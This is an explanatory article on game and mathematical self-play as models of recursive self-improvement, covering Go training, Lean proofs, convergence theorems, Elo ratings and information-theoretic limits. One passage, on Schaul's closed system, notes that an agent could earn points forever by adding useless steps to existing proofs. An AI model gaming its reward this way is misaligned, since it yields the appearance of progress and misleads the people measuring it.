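# Game self-play and mathematical self-play as models of recursive self-improvement

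## Self-play, recursive self-improvement and the question of limits

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system generates its own training experience by playing against itself or setting its own problems. Programs trained this way play chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go far better than any human. Newer programs invent mathematical statements and then try to prove them. Because training can continue in both settings without new examples from people, many writers treat self-play as a small working model of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could improve itself, then use the improved version to improve itself again, without limit.

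Whether self-play is a good model of recursive self-improvement depends on what "improve itself" and "without limit" mean. Writers use both phrases in several senses, and a training run can be good evidence for a claim in one sense but no evidence for it in another.

### A program that plays both sides of Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short enough for a computer to apply and work out the winner without human help.

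A program can learn Go by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. It plays moves and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's neural network, a mathematical formula with millions of adjustable numbers, so that rewarded moves become more likely. The network takes a board position and produces suggestions for the next move, along with an estimate of who will win. The program combines this network with tree search, which looks ahead systematically by considering possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and the further moves that branch from those replies.

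During training, the program plays both colours. At each turn, the network suggests some plausible moves, and the search follows them several turns ahead and picks one that is usually better than the network's first suggestion. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves found by the search straight away and predicts the result more accurately. Both sides therefore start the next game slightly stronger. AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned in roughly this way without any human games. Repeatedly searching for good solutions and training the model on them is called expert iteration.

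In symmetric self-play, copies of one agent (a program that acts) compete in the same role, as the two players do in Go. Because the agent plays an exact copy of itself, it wins about half its games at every level of skill. These mixed results help it learn which moves were good, whereas a beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, which creates a curriculum (a sequence of tasks ordered by difficulty) without anyone having to write one.

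### A program that sets its own theorems

Mathematics has no opponent, so self-play there uses an asymmetric form in which one role sets tasks and another solves them. When the tasks are theorems, a conjecturer proposes statements and a prover (called the solver in some papers) searches for proofs. Self-play in both games and mathematics also needs a verifier, a program that decides whether a result counts. The verifier applies the rules of the game in Go and checks a formal proof in mathematics.

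An ordinary proof is a piece of prose that persuades other mathematicians. A formal proof is closer to computer code: its author writes it in a precise language, and every step must follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, teach it with a small theorem about even numbers. With the names changed, the definition and the statement take two lines:

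```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem even_add (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n)
```

Read aloud, the first line is "Call a natural number n even if there exists a k such that n equals two times k," and the second is "Theorem: if m is even and n is even, then m plus n is even." The labels `hm` and `hn` name the two assumptions so that a proof can refer to them.

So far this is only a statement, and the prover has to supply a proof. The prover might write that since m and n are even, m = 2j and n = 2k for some natural numbers j and k, so m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is two times a natural number. Lean checks each step, and would reject the proof if it had 2jk in place of 2(j + k).

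The check is trustworthy because a small core program performs it. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that the tens of thousands of lines of code that help people write proofs may contain bugs, but a false proof cannot be accepted as long as the core checks the finished proof. The same lecture puts Lean's shared library, Mathlib, at about 283,000 theorems in 2026. A prover with access to the library can cite any of them.

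A conjecturer that chooses its own statements can pick ones that teach the prover nothing. If it proposes 2 + 2 = 4, Lean can confirm the statement by calculation and the prover learns nothing. If it proposes that m and n are both even whenever m + n is even, the prover will search in vain, because 1 + 1 is even but 1 is not. The theorem about sums of even numbers is useful to a prover that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Once the prover can prove it reliably, the conjecturer should move on, perhaps to the theorem in *Mathematics in Lean* that m × n is even whenever n is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes systems in which the task-setting role learns to pose problems at the edge of what the solver can manage. A Go program gets a well-matched opponent by playing a copy of itself, but these systems have to learn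 to produce well-matched problems, and they can learn to do it badly.

A Lean check also covers less than a Go result does. Winning is the whole aim of a game of Go, but Lean only verifies that a proof is correct for the statement as written. It does not test whether the statement is interesting, useful or more than a rewording of the previous one.

### Improving at a task and improving at improvement

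In the Go example, training changes the numbers inside the network, but the network's design, the search method, the reward and the rule for adjusting the numbers all stay as the programmers wrote them. After ten million games the program is a much better Go player, but it is no better at designing learning programs than it was at the start. This can be called fixed-procedure improvement, in which skill grows while the learning algorithm, set by people, stays the same.

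In recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at improving itself, so later gains depend on earlier ones. The Go program meets half of this description, which is probably why people make the comparison. Its later gains depend on its earlier ones because a stronger network makes a stronger opponent and better training examples. But the procedure that turns games into skill never improves. For that, the program would have to do something like rewrite its own adjustment rule so that it learned more from the next thousand games than it would have under the old rule.

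The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

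The first steps of this argument are hard to fault, but the conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose each machine designs the next, and their scores on some scale of design ability are 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good in economic terms: an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if another necessary input, such as computing power, runs short.

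Good's argument depends on the gains of each cycle adding to the capacity for the next. It does not require a single program that edits its own code. The feedback can pass through a whole research operation, including people, AI systems, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A stricter version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its code if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

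Some authors use "recursive" in a much weaker sense, for any loop in which outputs become later inputs. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) requires only that a self-improving system's outputs be of the same kind as its inputs, such as text, and return as inputs. A prover that trains on its own proofs qualifies, even if its learning algorithm never changes. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that people use the term for everything from any feedback at all to growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. They chose not to use it as a technical term in their own work.

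Sources therefore appear to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote, "We are not there yet." In the same month *From AGI to ASI* (2026) judged that weak loops, with people still involved, were arguably already running. Both can be right, since they apply different standards. Here "recursive self-improvement" has the stronger sense, in which the improvement process itself gets better, even if people still help.

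### Four things that "unbounded" can mean

Recursive and unbounded are also separate ideas, as the machines that never reach 120 show. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of the theory. And "unbounded" can stand for at least four claims:

1. The supply of tasks never ends.
2. Performance on one task never stops rising.
3. Skill spreads to ever more tasks.
4. The rate of improvement itself rises.

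An endless supply of mathematical tasks is easy to generate. A conjecturer could propose 2 + 2 = 4, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 4 + 4 = 8, and never run out of true statements that had not appeared before. A prover trained only on these statements would learn little beyond doubling numbers, however long it trained. Mathematics is inexhaustible, but that alone does not show that a prover will keep improving.

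Performance can't rise for ever on a task that has a best possible score. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful player can always force a draw, and no strategy guarantees a better result. Finding large prime numbers has no such limit, because there is always a larger prime. But a program that broke its own record every year might be able to do nothing else.

Skill spreads only if what a system learns on one task helps it on others. A Go program can be superhuman at Go without being good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because AI systems might rapidly get better at the measurable tasks of AI research without a matching gain in the rest of the economy.

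The claim that the rate of improvement rises is the closest to Good's intelligence explosion, and it can be stated precisely. Let A be the efficiency of AI training algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. With the number of researchers and computers fixed, the claim depends on how the yearly gain in A changes as A grows. Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially gains 0.1 a year, or 10%. The table shows what can happen by the time A reaches 2.

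| Yearly gain when A = 2 | Growth rate when A = 2 | Elasticity | Course of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.5% | about 0.58 | percentage growth slows |
| 0.20 | 10% | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.30 | 15% | about 1.58 | growth speeds up by itself |

Only an elasticity above 1 gives what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the elasticity stayed at 1.58, A would become infinite in a finite time, which is how they define an intelligence explosion when the quantity is AI capability. If it stayed at 0.58, A would still grow without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the one before, so there would be no explosion. A system can also accelerate for a while and then stall, because elasticities change. Algorithms can keep getting more efficient while a hard limit on the capability of the resulting models stops those models from improving at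 the same pace.

Evidence for one of the four claims is therefore not evidence for the others. Anyone who argues from the endless supply of theorems to an accelerating AI needs to justify each step separately.

### Ceilings and plateaus

A system may stop improving because it has reached the ceiling, which is the best performance the task allows, or because it has reached a plateau, where the training run levels off below that ceiling.

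Suppose a test has 500 mathematical statements, of which 460 have proofs and 40 are false. A prover that obeys the rules of logic can score at most 460, which is the ceiling. If a prover in training solves 120 statements after one day, 250 after two, 300 after three and 310 every day after that, it has reached a plateau at 310, with 150 provable statements still unproved. More days of the same training won't help, but a better conjecturer, a larger network or a different search method might.

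The curve alone does not show which of the two has happened. A score that levels off at 310 looks the same whether the ceiling is 310 or 460, and for hard problems nobody knows the ceiling in advance. The best sign of a plateau is another system that scores higher on the same test. A rising curve is not much more informative about what comes next. Anthropic concedes that the exponential trends in its data may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten.

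In some experiments, researchers choose the ceiling themselves. Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weaker model's performance, and the ceiling was the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work. However, the 97% applies to one task, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. This kind of ceiling is also a reference level that a better method might exceed.

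Two questions about self-play remain. The first is which conditions made it succeed in games, and how many of them mathematics shares. The second is what self-play in either field shows about whether the supply of tasks can be endless, whether gains on a single task can be endless, whether skill carries over to other tasks, and whether improvement speeds up. People have argued over the second question since AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017.

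## Theory: what self-play can reach in a two-player game with fixed rules

The rules of Go alone determine the best possible level of play. To see why, consider a smaller game in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters can take them all and win. A player who faces three loses, because either move leaves one or two for the opponent. A player who faces four or five can leave three and win, and a player who faces six loses again. The same reasoning shows, for every larger pile, whether the player to move can win and which moves do so. With 20 counters, for example, the winning move is to take two.

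The same reasoning covers chess and Go, with a third label for draws. It needs two players with opposite interests (a zero-sum game), no chance, no hidden information and a finite number of positions. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, but finds that most textbooks misstate what he proved. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a forced win could take. He argued that it never needs more moves than there are positions, because a player who reached the same winning position twice could have won sooner by playing the second continuation the first time. Dénes König noticed that the opponent might have replied differently the first time. László Kalmár closed this gap in the late 1920s and stated the theorem in its modern form. From every position, either one player can force a win or both can avoid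 losing, using a strategy that depends only on the current position.

This guaranteed result is called the value of the game, and it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An optimal strategy secures at least the value against every opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more. Chess and Go have values, but computing them is hard because a finite game can still be enormous. Full-size Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, and even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies.

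Rock-paper-scissors needs a different argument, because the players move at the same time and every fixed choice loses to some other choice. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games also have a value if players may choose at random. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. Then

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq).

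The left side is the most the first player can guarantee on average, and the right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first player to. In rock-paper-scissors both equal 0, and the optimal strategy is to play each move a third of the time. A player who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per game to an opponent who always plays paper. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching.

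The ceiling in these games is the most a player can guarantee against any opponent, but a player can win more against some opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal mixture breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper wins every game.

### Going round in circles

Self-play may never find the best strategy, even when one exists. For example, a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and trains against a copy of itself until it beats that copy, will end up always playing paper. The next version learns to play scissors, and the one after that learns to play rock. Each version wins every game against the previous one, but after three rounds of training the program is always playing rock again.

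Self-play makes progress if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) identify this as the assumption that fails here. It holds in what they call a transitive game, where every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result between v and w is f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

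The effect of self-play depends on the relative size of the two parts. For example, three agents, A, B and C, might have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, plus a cycle in which B gains against A, C against B and A against C, all by the same amount. The table gives the result for the agent named first, with a positive number for a win.

| Match | Ratings alone | With a cycle of size 1 | With a cycle of size 3 |
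|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| C against B | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| A against C | −2 | −1 | +1 |

With the small cycle, self-play moves from A to B to C and stays at C. A beats C when the cycle is large, so training keeps cycling through all three forever, even though C has the highest rating.

One remedy is to train against a population of agents instead of only the latest one. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which players divide limited resources between contests. Their methods, which weight the opponents by a Nash equilibrium among the agents found so far, did far better than plain self-play.

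Strategies can form cycles even in games with no hidden information, such as Go. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player begins by filling its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. A half has 180 usable points, so there are 180! possible orders, enough to encode about 1,000 bits. Each player then looks up both numbers in a table of who should beat whom, and plays on or resigns accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one very long cycle.

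Nobody trying to win would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that such cycles are mostly a feature of mediocre play. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The top is widest in the middle and narrows again at the upper end, where the strongest players win more through skill than through favourable matchups.

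This shape is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from samples of agents. For most of the games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents. These were mainly search programs of varying strength, and some agents tried to lose. The groups of agents that beat one another in cycles were largest at medium strength. In simulated training, small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment.

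If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why playing only the latest version could be enough in Go. A program with tree search starts at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. But even on the 3 by 3 board used in the Go experiment, the strongest group needed some variety of styles. Researchers later trained programs that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs, so some cycles extend well above human strength.

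### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A program can also escape the rock-paper-scissors loop by remembering more than its last opponent. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's entire record of moves. Suppose both players start with rock and switch only when another move would have scored better against the record. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times. After these 46 rounds, each player's record holds 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors. Always playing rock against that mixture would gain (21 − 15)/46, or about 0.13 points per game on average. After 15,151 rounds, the best possible gain has fallen to 0.007.

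Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these records approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but the guarantee applies to the record as a whole and constrains the current move very little. By round 15,151, both players have just made the same move 300 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could beat them every time.

Other learning methods have the same weakness. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that, under a broad family of rules that change strategy more smoothly, almost every run in a zero-sum game keeps returning close to its starting point. Averaging the strategies over a run solves this in theory, but *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that averages can be cumbersome for neural networks. Theorists have therefore looked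 for methods whose latest strategy converges, and *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that some modified forms of gradient descent have this property.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. In the rock-paper-scissors example, halving the opponent's possible gain takes about four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play would always shrink the gain at this rate or faster. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player in which each halving takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no fixed negative power of the number of rounds bounds the gain in every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built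 a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gain shrinks like t^(−1/k) after t rounds. When k is 8, for example, each player has 76 moves and each halving takes 256 times as many rounds.

These results concern games with a single simultaneous choice. For longer games, theorists use the Markov game, in which the players pass through a series of states and their moves affect which state comes next. Suppose there are S states, the players have A and B possible moves, and each game lasts H steps. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, gave a self-play algorithm that starts without knowing how moves lead to states and rewards. With high probability it comes within ε of equilibrium, meaning that the two players' possible gains from switching strategy add up to at most ε. The number of games it needs is of the order of

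H⁶ × S × (A + B) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can manage with fewer than the order of H³ × S × (A + B) / ε². Soon afterwards, *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) reduced H⁶ to H³, but with A × B in place of A + B.

Self-play can find near-optimal strategies without human examples if the game is zero-sum with a fixed length, both players see the state and each other's moves, and the algorithm keeps a table with a separate entry for each state. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the strategies used throughout training, so the program has to store them all.

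A table is impractical for Go because S is near 10^170, which makes the bound far larger than the number of games anyone could play. A neural network avoids the need for a table by treating similar positions alike. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so the evidence that self-play works in full-size Go comes from experiments.

Bai and colleagues also found that learning to beat one particular opponent can be harder than learning to play well against everyone. If the opponent's moves may depend on the whole history of the game, learning the best reply is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem so difficult that cryptographers build codes on it. Self-play avoids this difficulty because it aims to play well against everyone and does not need to find the best reply to any particular opponent.

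All these theorems are about opponents, but a conjecturer and a prover cooperate (Chen and Li, 2026, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*), so self-play in mathematics needs its own theory.

### Why an equal opponent is a good teacher

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, makes it possible to measure the benefit of a well-matched opponent. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

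E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a lead of 200 points, E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. With a lead of 800 points it is about 0.99.

If we ignore draws, the result of a game between equal players carries one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If the favourite wins 99% of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always the expected one.

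Training suffers in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues note that under Elo's model the learning signal vanishes against a much weaker opponent. The effect of a small improvement on the expected score E is proportional to E(1 − E), which is 0.25 between equals and about 0.01 at a gap of 800 points, so the improvement changes it about 25 times as much against an equal. Playing against a copy keeps the gap at zero however strong the program becomes.

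An even match does not guarantee learning. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies of a program that always plays rock are evenly matched, but they will draw every game.

### What a rising rating measures

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the adjustment. If K is 20, a player with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

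Human chess is an example. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million games from before and after much stronger neural-network chess programs became freely available in 2020. Draws, which are more common among stronger players, rose from about 24% of games to 28%, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Based on draw rates, a rating of 2000 after the change corresponded to about 2144 before it. The data do not show who used the programs, but the pattern is what one would expect if players at all levels had improved together.

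A rating can also go up when nothing has improved. Imagine a cycle of three strategies in which each scores 76% against the one before. If the programmers compare each new version only with its predecessor, they will record a gain of 200 points every round. After three rounds the rating is 600 points higher, but the program is back at its first strategy. Testing against a varied set of outside opponents helps catch this, and DeepMind's ratings for AlphaZero included matches against other programs.

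Near perfect play the opposite happens, and real improvements barely change the rating. Suppose that perfect players always draw with each other, and that a strong player makes a losing mistake in a fraction e of games against a perfect one. The perfect player wins those games and draws the rest, for an average score of ½ + e/2. If e is 50%, Elo's formula puts the perfect player 191 points ahead. If e is 5%, the lead is 17 points, and if e is 1%, it is between 3 and 4. Eliminating the mistakes in that last 1% of games would make the strong player perfect but raise its rating by less than 4 points.

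Top-level chess already looks rather like this. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the best chess programs. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult programs, about 95% of games between the top players end in draws. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, explains that ratings there had stagnated, and that the sport's governing body replaced its Elo-based system with his in 2023. These draws suggest that chess is a draw with perfect play, but they don't prove it, because two players with the same blind spot would also draw many games.

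Go almost never ends in a draw, but the arithmetic is the same. With perfect play, the same colour always wins. A perfect player wins every game with that colour, and wins with the other colour only when the opponent makes a mistake that gives up a winning position. If that happens in a fraction e of the games with the other colour, the perfect player's average score over both colours is ½ + e/2. But the gaps close only once such mistakes become rare, which may take a very long time on a large board.

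### Larger boards

Self-play in Go has a ceiling because the rules fix the size of the board. The other rules work on a board of n by n lines for any n, so there is no largest size. Each size has its own value and its own optimal strategies.

J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding who can win from a given position in n by n Go, under the Japanese rules on repetition, is EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, as many results of this kind do.

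Any program that limits its thinking time to a fixed power of n will therefore misjudge positions on some large boards. A better program could get some of those positions right but would misjudge others. So there is no final level of skill for such programs when the board can keep growing, even though there is one for each particular board.

The theorem does not settle whether self-play could keep improving as the boards grew, because it concerns worst-case positions, which might never arise in a game that starts from an empty board. Symmetric self-play also cannot enlarge the board, since the two copies play on whatever size they are given. Either people must change the size, or the system needs a second role that sets the tasks.

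## Theory: what self-play can reach in formal mathematics

In formal mathematics a conjecturer can always find harder problems, so nobody has to add them by hand, as one might enlarge a game's board. Results from the 1930s guarantee this for any formal system that can express basic arithmetic, is consistent (never proves a contradiction), and has proofs that a program can check. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every such system has statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

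A program can still list all the theorems by going through every possible text in order of length, sending each one to the verifier, and printing the statement proved whenever the text is a valid proof. Every provable statement eventually appears. But if a statement has not appeared after a year, nobody can tell from the list whether it has a very long proof or no proof at all.

Church's result also means that for any computable function f, even one that grows far faster than 2^n, there is a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than f(n) symbols, where n is the length of the theorem. Otherwise, a program could settle any statement by calculating f(n) and checking all texts up to that length, which Church proved impossible.

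*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the statement that the system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. If the system is consistent, the statement is true, and one can prove it by checking every text shorter than k symbols. Other proofs may be far shorter, but the logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that every proof needs at least on the order of √k symbols. If k is 10^100, the statement fits on one line, but its shortest proof has at least on the order of 10^50 symbols.

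No computable time limit is long enough to prove every theorem, so any prover that stops at such a limit will miss some theorems, and a better prover could find some of those. Go on ever larger boards has no final level of skill either, but exponential time is always enough to solve a position.

### A program that proves everything and learns nothing

Given unlimited time, the listing program proves every theorem that any prover could prove from the same axioms. Suppose it uses an alphabet of 100 characters and checks 10^18 texts a second. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would by now have checked every text of up to 17 characters, which is too short even for a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

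The listing program does not change as its list grows. Ability is better measured by what a prover can prove with a fixed amount of computing power, and by that measure the program never improves. Unless someone adds axioms, training cannot enable a prover to prove anything the program would not eventually list, but it can enable the prover to find in a minute a proof that the program would not reach in the lifetime of the universe.

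### Schaul's closed system

Schaul asks how far an agent could improve in a closed system, which receives no new information once it has started. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, but the measurements cannot get back in. The agent has to learn from a substitute that the designers build in at the start, such as a reward function. Schaul's abstract makes the bold claim that such an agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

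1. **Feedback.** The built-in feedback must be informative and must stay in line with what the observer measures. An agent can use good feedback to correct its behaviour, but it cannot correct the feedback.
2. **Coverage.** The agent's experience must keep covering everything the observer cares about. Feedback that always ranks good behaviour above bad is no help if the agent never tries the good behaviour.
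3. **Scale.** The agent needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul mostly leaves this condition aside, because a shortage would be temporary if computing power kept growing exponentially.

Schaul's example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open when he wrote. The system contains an agent, a proof verifier such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures to prove, and a second collection, empty at first, for lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the first collection, and it can also invent and store lemmas. Over time it may learn to break theorems into parts and invent more reusable lemmas, so that it proves a growing share of the first collection. "At some point", Schaul writes, the proved results include the Riemann hypothesis,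 and the observer stops the system.

Schaul admits that mathematics is not fully representative, because a verifier avoids most of the feedback problem. Some of the problem remains, however. If a proof counts as new whenever its text is different, the agent could earn points forever by adding useless steps to a proof it already has. Lean also provides no way to decide which lemmas are worth storing.

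The weak point of the example is the phrase "at some point". A frontier can expand forever without reaching a particular theorem, for example if the agent only proves more and more facts about doubling numbers. The coverage condition is supposed to prevent this. But a search that eventually covers every proof is easy to write. The listing program is one, and with unlimited time it would also find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul's agent is an advance only if it finds a proof much sooner, and that depends on the condition he leaves aside.

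### Can a closed system create information?

Some critics doubt that a closed system can improve at all, because it has no source of new information. Their argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

For example, if someone tosses ten coins and hides them, a model that has never seen the coins can't learn how they landed by training on its own guesses.

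*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a model trained on data it generated. If the model's own parameters are the only source of information about the target capability, each round of training can preserve or lose that information but cannot add to it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) calls such a loop a "closed amplifier", whose ceiling is the best arrangement of what the model already contained.

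A prover can improve by training on its own attempts if a verifier filters them. Suppose a prover writes a valid proof in 10% of its attempts at some theorem. If it learns to imitate all its attempts perfectly, it will still succeed 10% of the time. If it imitates only the attempts that Lean accepts, it will succeed more often. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* makes an exception for loops with outside verification, and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes one for a fixed verifier that is independent of the model. The latter also describes a judge model that had to infer its own marking criteria, which drifted even though the answers stayed the same.

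*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) concludes that self-play in Go and theorem proving is not closed in the relevant sense. The system generates its own games and proofs, but it cannot change the rules or the proof checker.

This is right, but under standard information theory the rules of Go can't keep supplying information over millions of games. The rules fit on a page, never change, and determine the best moves in every position, so anyone who knows them has no uncertainty left to remove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that by this reckoning AlphaZero learned little or nothing from its training, which is plainly wrong.

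Their explanation is that the standard theory assumes unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, knowing the rules is very different from knowing the strategy that follows from them. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point with a list of 1,024 entries, all zeros except for a single 1. The list holds 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner with time to inspect only half the entries obtains 5.5 bits on average, and one that inspects 1,023 obtains all 10. The extra inspections let the learner use more of the information already in the list.

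Computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps of a simple rule, in which each cell switches on or off depending on its own state and that of its two neighbours. The models quickly and fully learned a rule that produced repetitive patterns. They made no progress on a rule that produced apparent randomness, and they kept improving with more training on a rule that produced a mixture of randomness and structure. All three rules took the same amount of computation to run. Proving a million theorems could likewise yield a great deal to learn or almost nothing, depending on the theorems.

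For Go, the reply to the critics holds completely. The rules imply perfect play, and a closed system with enough time could find it. Self-play in Go has many times exceeded what the model could already do, so the critics' limit holds only if "what the model already contained" includes everything the rules imply. In that case the limit is perfect play, which hardly restricts the system.

In mathematics the reply holds for every theorem, because the axioms imply the theorem and enough computation will find a proof. It fails for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. No amount of computation from the standard axioms of set theory will settle that hypothesis, so mathematicians would have to add a new axiom. The axioms also don't specify which results mathematicians care about, so a system that begins with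 only axioms and a verifier can find what follows from them but has to guess which results people would want.

### Chen and Li's graph of theorems

Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of self-play training rounds. The information argument does not establish how quickly this number could grow.

In this theory, theorems are points on a graph, and edges join some pairs of them. Let p be the success rate at which a prover counts as able to prove a theorem. Two theorems can share an edge only if, for every prover of the type being trained, its success rates on them differ by at most p/2. If p is 50%, for example, a prover that succeeds half the time on one theorem must succeed at least a quarter of the time on each neighbouring theorem.

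Chen and Li illustrate this with powers of a number. A version small enough to check by hand uses the remainders when powers of 4 are divided by 11, which are 4, 5, 9, 3, 1, and then 4 again. One theorem is that some power of 4 leaves a remainder of 9, and its proof is the exponent 3. Multiplying by 4 once more gives the neighbouring theorem, that some power of 4 leaves a remainder of 3, and its proof is the exponent 4. A prover that can prove either theorem can prove the other by adding 1 to the exponent or subtracting 1 from it.

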